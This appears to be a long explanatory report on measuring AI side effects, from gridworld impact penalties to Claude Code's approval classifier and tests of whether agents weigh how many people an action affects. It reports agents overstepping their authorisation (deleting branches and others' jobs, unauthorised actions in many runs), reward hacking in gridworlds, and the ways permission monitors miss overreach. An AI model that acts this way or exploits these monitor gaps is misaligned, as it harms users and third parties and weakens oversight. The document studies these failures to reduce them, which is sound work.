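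Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If an agent driving on a motorway does nothing, it will probably crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that if side effects are measured against inaction, this agent would get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. This is the same baseline error as excusing an agent because an imagined careless employee would have done equally badly. A sensible baseline here is to stay in the lane, but somebody has to define safe driving first.

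### Gridworlds and SafeLife

Krakovna and colleagues tested these combinations in gridworlds, toy worlds made of a few squares. They scaled the results so that the desired behaviour scored 1 and the unsafe behaviour scored 0. In the world with the box, an agent with no penalty scored 0, as did one penalised for being unable to return to the baseline. Agents with the relative reachability or attainable utility preservation penalty scored close to 1.

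A penalty with the wrong baseline, though, could be worse than no penalty. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 when the belt carried the sushi and 0.98 when it carried the vase, since it had little reason to interfere with either. Adding relative reachability with the starting-state baseline lowered the sushi score to 0, and adding it with the inaction baseline and *γ* below 1 lowered the vase score to 0. The stepwise inaction baseline avoided both failures.

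Turner and colleagues ran tests in five gridworlds, including one in which a person walks across the agent's path and another with an off-switch. Their full method passed all five. Relative reachability, which they ran with the inaction baseline and with penalties only for losses, passed three. They attributed most of the difference to those two choices, and expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used their method's baseline and penalized the same changes. Their most surprising result was that five randomly generated auxiliary goals were enough to prevent the side effect in the box world.

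Gridworlds have dozens of states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow or die depending on how many neighbours each cell has. An agent earns reward for building or removing certain patterns, and its side effects are the damage it does to green patterns that don't affect its reward. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli trained agents on four such tasks with a single auxiliary goal that a neural network produced from random exploration. The table compares these agents with agents trained the same way without a penalty.

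| Task | Side effects, as a share of those without a penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

A cruder penalty, for every cell that differed from its starting state, protected the green patterns better in two of the three tasks where nothing else moved. In the task with random new cells, the agent given this penalty wandered about and usually earned no reward. The weakness of the starting-state baseline therefore also appears in a world with billions of states. When the researchers raised *λ* far enough, their own agent stopped moving.

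These 2020 results were good for such a general method, but SafeLife has no people in it. The experimenters decided that green cells mattered and that all of them mattered equally.

### Whose options?

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both measure what the agent itself could still do, so they count harm to others only if it changes the agent's own options. In the six-square room, the vase affected the penalty because one of the auxiliary goals happened to involve it. If that goal is removed, leaving only C, the penalty is 0.22 for the direct route and 0.43 for the longer one, which pushes the agent towards the vase.

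*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a tall robot that puts an object on a high shelf, where the robot can still reach it but shorter people can't. The shop's agent from earlier is a more extreme case. Its penalty for sending a false recall notice to 200,000 customers is close to zero, because the agent can still do nearly everything it could do before and a boundary error leaves out every third party.

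Writing in 2018 on the forum LessWrong as TurnTrout, Turner considered measuring what humanity could still achieve, but he thought this was complicated and found that measuring the agent's own abilities led to better behaviour. In a gridworld, the agent's abilities are often a fair substitute for humanity's. For example, a collision with the walking person removes that person from the world, which changes what the agent can do afterwards. The substitute is much worse when the agent and the people around it have different bodies, belongings or needs, as software and its users do.

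Some researchers therefore put other parties into the reward directly. In an early attempt, *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019), the agent estimates another's gain or loss by working out what it would receive itself if they swapped places. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, drop the assumption that everyone wants the same things. Their agent finishes its task, and then others use the world it leaves behind. At its last step, the agent receives

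$$\alpha_1 r_1 + \gamma \sum_i \alpha_i\, \mathbb{E}\big[V_i(s')\big],$$

where $r_1$ is its own reward and $V_i(s')$ is the total reward that party *i* can expect if the agent leaves the world in state *s′*. The average is taken over what party *i* might want, since the agent may not know. The researchers call the weights *α* caring coefficients. If every coefficient except the agent's own is zero, the agent ignores everyone else.

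In a related experiment, two agents work at the same time in a workshop that has only one key, and the learning agent also receives a share of the other's reward.

| Weight on the other agent | What the learning agent does | Its own reward | The other's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other use the key first | −33 | −25 |

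An agent that returns the key loses 1 point and saves the other agent 90, so returning it is worthwhile if the other agent's points have any weight above 1/90. The weight could be wrong by a factor of 50 and the behaviour might well stay the same. If the other agent is left out altogether, it loses 90 points. At least in this workshop, counting an agent at all matters far more than getting its exact weight right.

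Giving another agent too much weight also causes harm. In another of their examples, a neighbour loses 20 points whenever somebody walks through the garden. An agent with a weight of 10 on the neighbour spends 50 points on a fence, and the fence forces a third agent to take a longer path.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that agents' rewards may differ greatly in scale, which makes the weights hard to set. They also leave open where realistic estimates of other people's future rewards would come from. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, a later version of the work, nevertheless argues that an agent has to consider effects on others explicitly.

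Klassen and colleagues apply the idea to planning, in which a program searches for a sequence of actions instead of learning by trial and error. They score a plan by adding up the weights of the goals that other parties could reach before it but not afterwards. In their example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every square it touches. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash at a fountain, but neither will cross the oil. The direct route blocks all three goals and scores 3. The truck can clean up to three squares, and a plan that cleans the right ones scores 1.

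The tests compared this approach with changing as few facts about the world as possible. They covered ten planning problems, not counting two enlarged copies of one problem.

| What the planner minimises | Facts changed | Other parties' plans blocked | Other parties' goals blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing but the cost of its own plan | 77 | 40 | 6 |
| Number of facts changed | 50 | 33 | 4 |
| Number of others' plans blocked | – | 11 | – |
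| Number of others' goals blocked | – | – | 1 |

Cutting the number of changes by a third helped other parties much less than considering their plans and goals directly. In one problem, the plan with the fewest changes blocked a goal that the ordinary plan left achievable. The problems are small, and the researchers are cautious about generalizing from them.

Their score counts a goal as lost only if it becomes impossible. A plan that makes 200,000 people walk an extra minute blocks nobody's goal, so it scores zero, which is an aggregation error. Klassen and colleagues mention that one could also count goals that become harder to reach, which would be essential for measuring diffuse harm.

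### The sum and the worst-off

Once other parties are in the formula, somebody has to decide how to combine them. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues offer an alternative to adding up, which is to give the agent credit only for the party who ends up worst off:

$$\alpha_1 r_1 + \gamma \min_i \alpha_i\, \mathbb{E}\big[V_i(s')\big].$$

They show how the rules differ using an example in which agents take turns playing with a doll. Each agent loses a point for every step it walks, and the first agent decides where to leave the doll for the others. Suppose the doll lies at one end of a corridor ten steps long. One agent will enter at that end, and four others will enter at the far end.

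| Where the first agent leaves the doll | Total steps for the others | Longest walk |
|---|---|---|
| At the far end, with the four | 10 | 10 |
| In the middle | 25 | 5 |
| Where it found it | 40 | 10 |

Adding up the losses favours moving the doll to the far end, while protecting the worst-off favours the middle. A third rule in the same paper penalises the agent for making anyone worse off than at the start but gives no credit for improvements, so the doll stays where it is. This keeps the lone agent's advantage but means 40 extra steps for everybody else.

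The argument for the middle is that nobody has to walk the whole corridor to save others a few steps. But because only the longest walk counts, the middle would remain the answer even with four million agents at the far end. This is a serious fault when harm is diffuse. An agent that looks only at the worst-off would cost 200,000 similar customers $1 each, a total of $200,000, to avoid costing one customer $2.

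The definition of stakes in *H* adds up harms and avoids that result. It also allows a large loss to one person if enough others gain a little, which many people find unacceptable. To prevent this, an operator can add a separate limit on what any one person may lose. The sum is still needed because harm spread across many people can be large in total even when each person's loss is below the limit.

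### Can an impact measure be neutral?

Researchers have mostly given up hope that impact measures can work without an account of what people value, though much of the measures' early appeal was that they seemed not to need one. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. If one process gives off a tonne of poison and another gives off ten tonnes of oxygen, the system will choose the poison because there is less of it. No value of *λ* solves this, because a high one shuts the plant and a low one lets the system release poison. A penalty on all change would also discourage the system from taking carbon dioxide out of the air, even if it found a free way to do so.

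In an interview with the podcast AXRP, Krakovna discusses an agent that might knock a bucket of water into a swimming pool. If the water is ordinary, nobody minds, but if there was something special about it, the spill could be a real loss. The physical change is much the same in both cases, and only a person's preferences make one spill worse than the other. Krakovna grants that a useful measure of side effects probably can't ignore values, a point she credits to Rohin Shah. A commenter on Turner's 2018 post similarly objects that it is hard for one measure to be independent of values, prevent every catastrophe and still let the agent do anything useful.

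Krakovna replies that neutrality isn't essential. Designers can put human preferences into the weights on states, or into the way the agent describes the world. A critic may then ask why designers shouldn't drop the measure and teach the agent everything people value. Krakovna isn't certain, but thinks a separate penalty for impact may be easier for people to inspect than one large learned reward. It may also be easier to capture roughly what people don't want than to capture everything they do want.

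Turner gives a narrower defence in a later review of his own post. He argues that the worst thing an agent can do is gain power over people, since power helps with almost any goal. Penalizing an agent for becoming more able to achieve its goals would discourage this without requiring any knowledge of human values. If he is right, the measure could prevent some catastrophes, but it would do little about 200,000 wasted minutes, because wasting that time gives the agent no power.

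Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high penalty as a signal to consult the designer instead of subtracting it from the reward. The measure would then only have to detect a large change, and a person would judge whether the change was good or bad. That would deal with the oxygen case but not the recall notice, since a measure of the agent's own options would never trigger the consultation.

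### Language-model agents

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures side effects of language-model agents on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. Across 11 models, 15.2% of 2,211 runs included an action that the user hadn't authorised, such as changing the wrong item or contacting the wrong person. The rate was still 12.8% among runs that achieved the user's goal. It was 38.8% when the request was ambiguous and averaged 8.4% otherwise. The test measures whether actions were authorised, not how harmful they were, so a trivial slip counts as much as a disastrous one. The paper doesn't test any penalty for side effects.

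Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, put four models from 2025 into text versions of the old gridworlds, including the one with the box. The models saw the grid and the available moves but no description of the aim. They scored 6.4 to 9.5 points higher on the visible reward than on a hidden score that also reflects safety, where a perfect result is about 45. GPT-5-mini, for example, scored 41.2 on the visible reward and 34.8 on the hidden score. So these models sometimes left the box in a bad place, but since they weren't told the aim, the result shows only what they do by default. This study didn't test an impact penalty either.

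Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, did test one, in a form adapted from attainable utility preservation. Their agent, a Claude model, plays text adventure games that offer chances to lie, steal and hurt people. Five smaller Claude models score each possible action, one for harm, one for honesty and so on. The penalty adds up how far each score differs from the score of a safe baseline action $a_0$:

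$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_i \big|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\big|.$$

The scores *q* take the place of the agent's ability to pursue auxiliary goals. Nobody has to guess *λ*, because it adjusts itself after every step:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + 0.1\,(\ell_t - \alpha).$$

Here $\ell_t$ counts the violations the agent could have avoided at that step, and *α* is the violation rate the operator will accept. With *α* at 10%, one violation raises *λ* by 0.09 and each clean step lowers it by 0.01, so the changes balance at one violation every ten steps. The table gives average results over ten runs of 100 steps in one of the games.

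| Setting | Violation rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the safest action | 0% | 35.0 |

The loosest target cut violations by about two fifths with no visible loss of reward. Lowering the target to 5% reduced the reward by more than a quarter.

Overman and Bayati got these results by giving up neutrality. The overseers judge actions by named moral standards, and the baseline is whichever action has the fewest violations, so the method needs a good judge of harm from the start. In these games, the judge was another copy of the model that was playing. The method also needs prompt feedback on whether each action did harm, which is seldom available when the victims are strangers or the damage comes late.

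Overman and Bayati add that controlling a long-run rate is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. It also handles scale poorly, because the loss counts violations rather than victims. A lie to one customer and the same lie to 200,000 could raise *λ* by the same amount.

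## How Claude Code decides which actions need approval

Like Overman and Bayati's penalty, the gate in Claude Code relies on a second model to judge harm. Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for programmers, and it works on real computers instead of in text games. It edits files and runs commands, some of which reach systems that many people share. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, lists cases in which the company's agents, trying to help, did more than the user wanted. One deleted branches (parallel versions of shared code) after misreading an instruction. Another tried to restructure a production database (one in live use).

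Claude Code used to ask the user before almost every edit or command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by August 2026 users were approving 97% of these requests, which suggests that many had stopped reading them. That month, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In auto mode, a second model called the classifier reviews the agent's actions instead.

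### What the classifier checks

Claude Code can read and search files without the classifier's approval, because this changes nothing. It can also edit files inside the project folder, since programmers keep earlier versions and can undo a bad edit. Most other actions go to the classifier, including commands, web requests and changes elsewhere on the machine. Claude Code therefore sorts actions by reversibility first, and estimates harm only for the rest.

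The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking. If it flags the action, the second reasons at length before deciding. When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The original list had more than twenty block rules, in four groups.

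| What the rules prevent | Example |
|---|---|
| Destroying or leaking data | Deleting cloud storage in bulk |
| Weakening security | Turning off logging |
| Trusting unknown sources | Running code copied from an outside project |
| Skipping review or affecting others | Changing shared resources or jobs that the agent didn't create |

The last group protects some third parties. In one example, a user says "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared computer cluster. The agent finds the job with the most similar name and tries to delete it. The classifier blocks the deletion because the job may belong to somebody else.

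Anthropic has since added more rules of this kind. *Choose a permission mode* lists commands on a shared cluster that go beyond what the user named and affect other people's jobs. It also lists deleting a database or similar resource that Claude did not create, unless the user named it or a more specific rule applies. Claude may delete the exact jobs it started earlier in the same session.

Asking who created something is a quick way to guess who would miss it. The guess is often right for a job that started ten minutes ago, but it is less reliable for a database, because the employee who set it up may have left years ago while a million customers still depend on it.

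These rules reduce boundary error mostly for colleagues and other users of the same machines. The published list has no rule that depends on how many people outside the company an action affects. An agent that wasted a minute of time for each of 200,000 strangers would not obviously break any rule on the list, unless it also leaked data or damaged a system.

### Whose permission counts?

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' agents and on 52 real actions that had gone too far.

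| Classifier | Ordinary actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The full classifier blocked about 40 of the ordinary actions and missed about nine of the 52 overreaching ones. With so few overreaching actions, the actual false-negative rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

The second stage gets rid of most false alarms but lets more overreaching actions through. Whether that is a good trade depends on two numbers that Anthropic has not published, namely how often agents overreach and how much harm they do when they succeed. Suppose there is one overreaching action for every 10,000 ordinary ones, and each false alarm wastes a dollar's worth of time. For every 10,000 ordinary actions, the second stage saves $810 and adds 0.104 missed actions. It is worth having if the average missed action does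 less harm than

$$\frac{\$810}{0.104} \approx \$7{,}800.$$

If agents overreach ten times as often, that limit falls to about $780. An operator who omits harm to outsiders from the average will overestimate how worthwhile the second stage is.

The 52 test cases may also leave out such harm, because they came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. If an action hurt only people outside the company, perhaps nobody inside noticed.

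In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented to the action. In one case, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed change to shared code, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the code's history. In others, it treated approval of one action as permission for a similar action later. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

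Interpreting the user's words more accurately would fix many of these errors, but it can't establish anyone else's consent. Anthropic's guide to configuring the classifier describes one default rule, against sending private data outside, that applies whatever the user says. The user can lift the other default blocks by describing the exact action. Letting the user do this is reasonable when only the user's own work is at risk. But one of these blocks stops an agent from putting a customer's email address in a bug report, and the user can lift it by naming both the detail and the recipient, even if the customer hasn't agreed.

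Anthropic has a practical reason for this design. Some users have authority over other people's property. A cluster's administrator, for example, sometimes has to cancel a stranger's job, and a gate that required the stranger's consent would be useless to the administrator. Users could also take the same action by hand, so blocking the agent may change little. But an action can do a lot of harm even when the user has the authority to take it. A gate could let the administrator cancel the job and still take the owner's loss into account, for instance by asking for confirmation if the job has been running for a week.

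Users also leave a lot unsaid. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the checkers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code on 128 deliberately vague requests. For instance, a user might ask for old files to be deleted without mentioning that some belong to a colleague. The checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond what the answer key allowed. Of the 143 such actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the results of earlier commands.

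Yang and colleagues then added the missing rules to the requests and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

| Checker | Overreaching actions missed, before → after | Permitted actions blocked, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

The agents also improved. When they repeated the tasks with the rules in the request, none proposed an action outside the limits in 384 runs. An operator should expect worse results in practice, because the researchers took the added rules from the answer key. Earlier in the year, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) had also found that Claude Code's classifier missed far more than 17% of overreaching actions when the requests were deliberately ambiguous.

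A third party, such as a colleague whose files are at risk, isn't part of the conversation and can't add instructions to the request. An operator can protect that colleague with a standing rule that an agent leaves other people's files alone unless someone with authority over those files has said otherwise.

### The classifier compared with people

A gate that misses 17% of overreaching actions may still be better than the people it replaces. To find out, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm to work on a coding task in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it.

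The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers stopped about 17% of commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's block rate did not change with session length.

The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. If both had reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, less than one percentage point more than the classifier did alone.

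These rates can serve as *q* in the gate rule, which holds an action when its expected harm exceeds *c*/*q*. If a person earning $60 an hour takes 12 seconds to check a request, *c* is 20 cents. If the classifier's computing costs one cent, each false alarm costs a dollar, and 0.4% of ordinary actions trigger false alarms, *c* is 1.4 cents.

| Reviewer | *q* | Review is worthwhile if expected harm exceeds |
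|---|---|---|
| Person, early in a session | 0.17 | $1.18 |
| Person, on average | 0.136 | $1.47 |
| Person, after 50 requests | 0.05 | $4.00 |
| Classifier | 0.89 | 1.6 cents |

With these costs, it makes sense to run the classifier on almost any action that could do harm, but to ask a person only about the more serious ones. Review quality matters even more when the stakes are high. If an action's expected harm is $1,000, a tired reviewer lets through $950 of it on average, and the classifier $110.

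The study probably underestimates people somewhat. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and a programmer about to wipe a real database may read more carefully. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas the classifier is weakest at judging what the user has allowed. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

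People pay attention to some requests. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts work, and 3% of requests to approve single actions. A plan also covers many actions that could share the same mistake, so an operator may get more from one careful review of the plan than from 50 hurried reviews of single actions later.

The value of *q* depends on the kind of harm. Anthropic measured its 89% on dangerous commands, not on actions that harm other people without harming the operator. A false recall notice sent to 200,000 customers has an expected harm of $20,000. If the classifier has only a 1% chance of stopping it, because no rule covers that kind of mistake, the expected harm falls only to $19,800. An operator can't estimate that chance from a test set in which every bad action damages the operator's own systems.

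### A severity scale that ends at the company

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of review in real use. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model scored the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and separately scored how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

| Score | What it means | Example |
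|---|---|---|
| 10 | Irreversible harm to a whole company | Leaking all of its source code |
| 7 | Harm to a production system | Deleting rows from a live database |
| 0 | Fully reversible, on the user's own machine | Overwriting a scratch file |

Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved harm rated 7 or more that the user had not explicitly asked for. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because people chose which mode to use, and may have chosen differently for risky work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often serious harm occurs across all sessions in either mode.

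The scale's published examples also range only from a scratch file to a company, so it's hard to say where harm to the public belongs. The shop's false recall notice can't be unsent and wastes $200,000 worth of people's time, but it doesn't delete or leak anything. A grader thinking about the company's systems might give it a 2, while one thinking about the readers might give it an 8.

The scale stops at 10, so even a grader who counts everyone affected can't distinguish between the most harmful actions. Leaking a ten-person company's source code is a 10 by the published definition. Leaking ten million patients' medical records can't score higher, although it affects a million times as many people. The database example has the same weakness, since the deleted rows could be old shopping baskets or next week's hospital appointments. This valuation error comes from describing the system that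 broke instead of the people who needed it.

Counting only the sessions that score 7 or more for harm adds an aggregation error, because the total would leave out even a thousand sessions that each score 6.

An operator could avoid much of this by scoring the total harm to everyone affected on a scale where each extra point means ten times as much harm. If the score is the base-10 logarithm of the loss in dollars, a leak that costs one company $10 million scores 7, and the wrong recall notice scores 5.3. A mistake that costs 300 million people ten cents each totals $30 million and scores about 7.5, higher than the leak. Graders would still have to guess the amounts, often poorly, but an error of a factor of three would change the score by only about half a point.

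### Eight thousand irreversible calls

Flagged sessions are weak evidence about ordinary use. Anthropic's February 2026 sample of nearly a million tool calls is broader, because it came from the many businesses that build agents on its models. In that sample, 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000, looked irreversible.

Anthropic also grouped similar calls and averaged Claude's risk scores for them. A score of 1 means the action has no consequences if it goes wrong, and 10 means it could do substantial harm.

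| Kind of action | Average risk |
|---|---|
| Planting hidden code that steals login keys | 6.0 |
| Moving containers of sodium metal in a laboratory | 4.8 |
| Showing patients' medical records to users who request them | 4.4 |
| Responding to fires and giving fire-safety information | 3.6 |
| Releasing fixes to live websites and applications | 3.6 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 |

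Anthropic thinks many of the riskiest groups were security tests, which makes the first row less alarming than it looks. Some of the other actions, including the trades, may also have been simulated.

The scores put actions in a rough order by how bad they could be if they went wrong, but they are not estimates of stakes. They include no separate figure for how likely that harm is. Anthropic set no fixed criteria for each level and advises using the scores to compare actions, not as absolute measurements, so a 4 is not twice as bad as a 2. Fire-safety information and website fixes both average 3.6, yet bad advice in a fire could kill somebody, while a bad fix to a small website might cost a few hundred dollars. American regulators have valued a life at $9.1 million, so two mistakes with the same score could differ in cost by a factor of tens of thousands.

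The count of irreversible calls also omits how many people each call affects. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer. Suppose that 7,999 of the 8,000 calls each emailed one person and the last emailed 200,000. That last call would reach about 25 times as many people as all the others together, but it would still count as one call out of 8,000.

Claude scored each call separately because Anthropic cannot reliably tell which calls from other companies' agents belong to the same task. Those companies have records of which calls belong together, so they could score a whole task at once.

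### What developers tell models to weigh

Besides block rules and risk scores, Claude gets guidance from *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026), a long document about the values it should have. Anthropic trains Claude on this document, which lists what Claude should consider when an action might do harm. Most of the list matches the formula for *H*.

| What Claude should consider | Part of the estimate |
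|---|---|
| How likely the harm is | $p_i$ |
| How severe it is, and whether anyone can reverse it | $s_i$ |
| How many people it affects | The number of terms in the sum |
| What difference Claude's action makes, for example if the information is freely available | The second sum |
| Whether the people at risk consented, and how vulnerable they are | No term of its own |
| Whether Claude caused the harm directly, and how responsible it is | No term of its own |

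The constitution goes further than the block rules by treating the number of people affected as a reason for caution in itself and by telling Claude to give weight to people who are not its users or operators. Askell and colleagues compare Claude to a builder who does what clients want but follows the safety codes that protect other people. In their example of consent, a user asks for information that could harm only that user, so the user's consent is enough.

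The list does not mention when the harm occurs. Presumably Claude should care about a harm that arrives in 30 years, but it has no guidance on whether to discount that harm or by how much. The list also includes considerations that have more to do with blame than with stakes. If somebody tricks Claude into sending a false recall notice, Claude is less responsible, but the readers lose just as much time. An approval gate should be based on the readers' lost time rather than on Claude's responsibility.

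Askell and colleagues deliberately give no weights or thresholds. They say fixed rules are easier to predict and harder to manipulate, but often fail in situations nobody foresaw. They also worry that training a model to follow a narrow rule whose purpose it doesn't understand may change its character in other ways. So they keep strict rules for a few extreme cases, such as helping to make weapons that could kill large numbers of people, and otherwise rely on judgement.

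That approach is probably right for many moral questions, but it is less convincing for diffuse harm. Someone with excellent judgement may still feel that a dollar lost by each of 200,000 people is a small matter, and multiplication corrects that feeling better than good character does. A model could do the calculation first, then use its judgement for what the calculation leaves out. Researchers have begun to test whether current models consider the number of people affected without being reminded.

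OpenAI's Codex uses a shorter list. Its checker rates how far the user has authorised an action and, separately, how much damage it could do. This division is sensible because a user can authorise something dangerous or not authorise something harmless. Yang and colleagues found that the checker didn't always combine the two ratings well. In one run with the missing rules supplied, it gave a low authorisation rating to 76 of the 84 actions that broke those rules. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. For 15 of the 16 it approved, it said among its reasons that the action was reversible, limited in scope or small in scale.

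An action that looks small and reversible to a checker can still be a nuisance for someone else. If an agent deletes a colleague's files and a backup exists, the colleague still has to notice the loss, find the backup and restore the files. That might take the colleague an hour, while someone else benefits from the deletion.

The most useful idea in the constitution for estimating stakes is to imagine that a thousand different users have sent the same message. Claude can't tell which of them mean harm, so its answer works as a policy towards all of them. Askell and colleagues say that some requests are too dangerous to grant even if only one user in a million would misuse the answer. To put numbers on this, suppose that one user would use it to kill 1,000 people. At $9.1 million per death, the expected harm per answer is

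$$\frac{1{,}000 \times \$9.1\text{ million}}{1{,}000{,}000} = \$9{,}100.$$

Claude should then refuse unless the answer is worth more than $9,100 to a typical user. A model that rounds one in a million down to zero would give everyone the answer.

The same exercise works for actions as well as answers. Copies of an agent will often make the same choice in the same situation, so a small mistake can repeat across a million sessions. Suppose each instance costs strangers one cent. The classifier pays for itself only at 1.6 cents or more, so a gate that evaluates one action at a time would let every instance through. Together they would do $10,000 of harm, most of which a developer might prevent by spending an afternoon on one new rule.

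## Whether agents notice how many people an action affects

A new rule that prevents a million losses of one cent is worth an afternoon's work, but recognizing this requires multiplying the size of each loss by the number of losses. An agent in the middle of a task may never do that multiplication, and the classifier that checks the agent may not either. Both are language models that learned much of their judgement from human writing, and a well-known experiment suggests that people can be surprisingly bad at taking such numbers into account.

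### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

In the early 1990s, the economist William Desvousges and colleagues asked shoppers in Atlanta what they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in uncovered ponds of waste oil. The average answer was $80 among shoppers who read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, $78 among those who read 20,000, and $88 among those who read 200,000.

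Psychologists and economists call this scope neglect, which means judging a harm with little regard to how many it affects. To measure it, suppose that somebody's estimate of a harm grows in proportion to $n^e$, where *n* is the number of victims. If *e* is 1, twice as many victims double the estimate, and if *e* is 0 the number makes no difference. For the birds,

$$e = \frac{\ln(88/80)}{\ln(200{,}000/2{,}000)} \approx 0.02.$$

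A gate can work despite some scope neglect. In the shop's message example, each reader stood to lose 10 cents on average, and the gate held the message if the total expected harm was above $20. A judge who correctly estimates the harm to one reader, but multiplies it by the number of readers raised to the power *e*, will estimate $0.10 × 200,000ᵉ for the whole mailing, which is above $20 if *e* is more than about 0.43. A judge as insensitive to scope as the shoppers would estimate 13 cents and release the message.

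Researchers still disagree about how typical the shoppers were. Exxon paid for the study after the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill off Alaska, when it faced possible damages based on surveys of this kind. Critics also pointed out that the shoppers had read what share of all the birds the nets would save, which was under 1% for the two smaller numbers and about 2% for the largest. Anyone who went by the percentages had little reason to offer more. In 1997 the economist Richard Carson, who had worked on a rival survey for the state of Alaska, listed more than thirty studies in which people offered significantly more money for larger benefits.

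Desvousges and two colleagues replied in 2012 that a statistically significant increase can still be far too small. With enough respondents, even the difference between $80 and $88 would be significant. They reviewed about a hundred studies and found that roughly a third passed every test of scope, and few contained the information needed to judge whether the increase was big enough.

An offer of money shouldn't rise in full proportion to the number of birds, because the person paying has a limited budget. Someone who would give $80 for 2,000 birds can't give $8,000 for 200,000. A gate that estimates harm to strangers has no such limit, so there is no reason for its estimate to level off as the number of people affected grows.

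### Changing one fact at a time

In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond to scale and to five other things that can make an action riskier. They started from 157 records of agents doing ordinary jobs, with no attacker involved. They cut each record off when a risk appeared, or just before the agent acted on it, and asked a model for its next thought and action. Then they changed one fact, kept the user's request and the agent's earlier steps the same, and asked again. In one record, a user wants a computer shut down at midnight. The computer is running video-editing software in the original and an intensive-care monitor in the altered version.

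| Factor | What it measures | Less risky | More risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm intensity | How bad the direct result of the action is | A scheduling error | Leaked passwords |
| Scale | How many people, files or systems the action touches directly | One recipient | All employees |
| Target susceptibility | How sensitive or defenceless the target is | An adult who knows computers | A child |
| System dependency | How much else relies on the thing the agent changes | A personal draft | A company's email template |
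| Oversight | Whether anyone can stop the action before it takes effect | A compulsory confirmation | Automatic execution |
| Reversibility | How fully anyone can restore what the action changed | A file in the bin | A secret made public |

Scale here includes only what an action affects directly, so it is narrower than in the formula for *H*. If an agent breaks one database that a million customers rely on, only the database counts toward scale, and the customers count under system dependency.

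The finished test has 1,249 items, and Shang and colleagues ran 20 models on it. In half of the items, the agent can do what the user asked without causing the harm. In the other half it can't, so it should ask, refuse or suggest something else. Three AI judges decided by majority vote whether each action was safe. People agreed with a larger panel of such judges on 79% of a sample, so individual labels aren't fully reliable. The strongest models tested, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, acted unsafely on 5–7% of items with a safe way to comply and on 27–40% of items without one. Newer models have since overtaken them.

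Among the items without a safe way to comply, the average unsafe rate was highest when the changed fact was oversight (60%), followed by scale (57%), target susceptibility (41%) and harm intensity (38%).

The 57% combines the effect of the edit with how hard the scenario already was, so it doesn't by itself show that agents don't notice scale. Only records that already contain something to count, such as recipients or files, can have their scale raised, and agents may do badly on such records at any scale. For nine of the models, Shang and colleagues therefore took the cases that an agent had handled safely before the edit and counted how many it handled unsafely afterwards.

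| Models | Became unsafe at larger scale | Became unsafe with less oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Four leading models | 7 of 45 (16%) | 16 of 44 (36%) |
| Five smaller open models | 7 of 33 (21%) | 29 of 42 (69%) |
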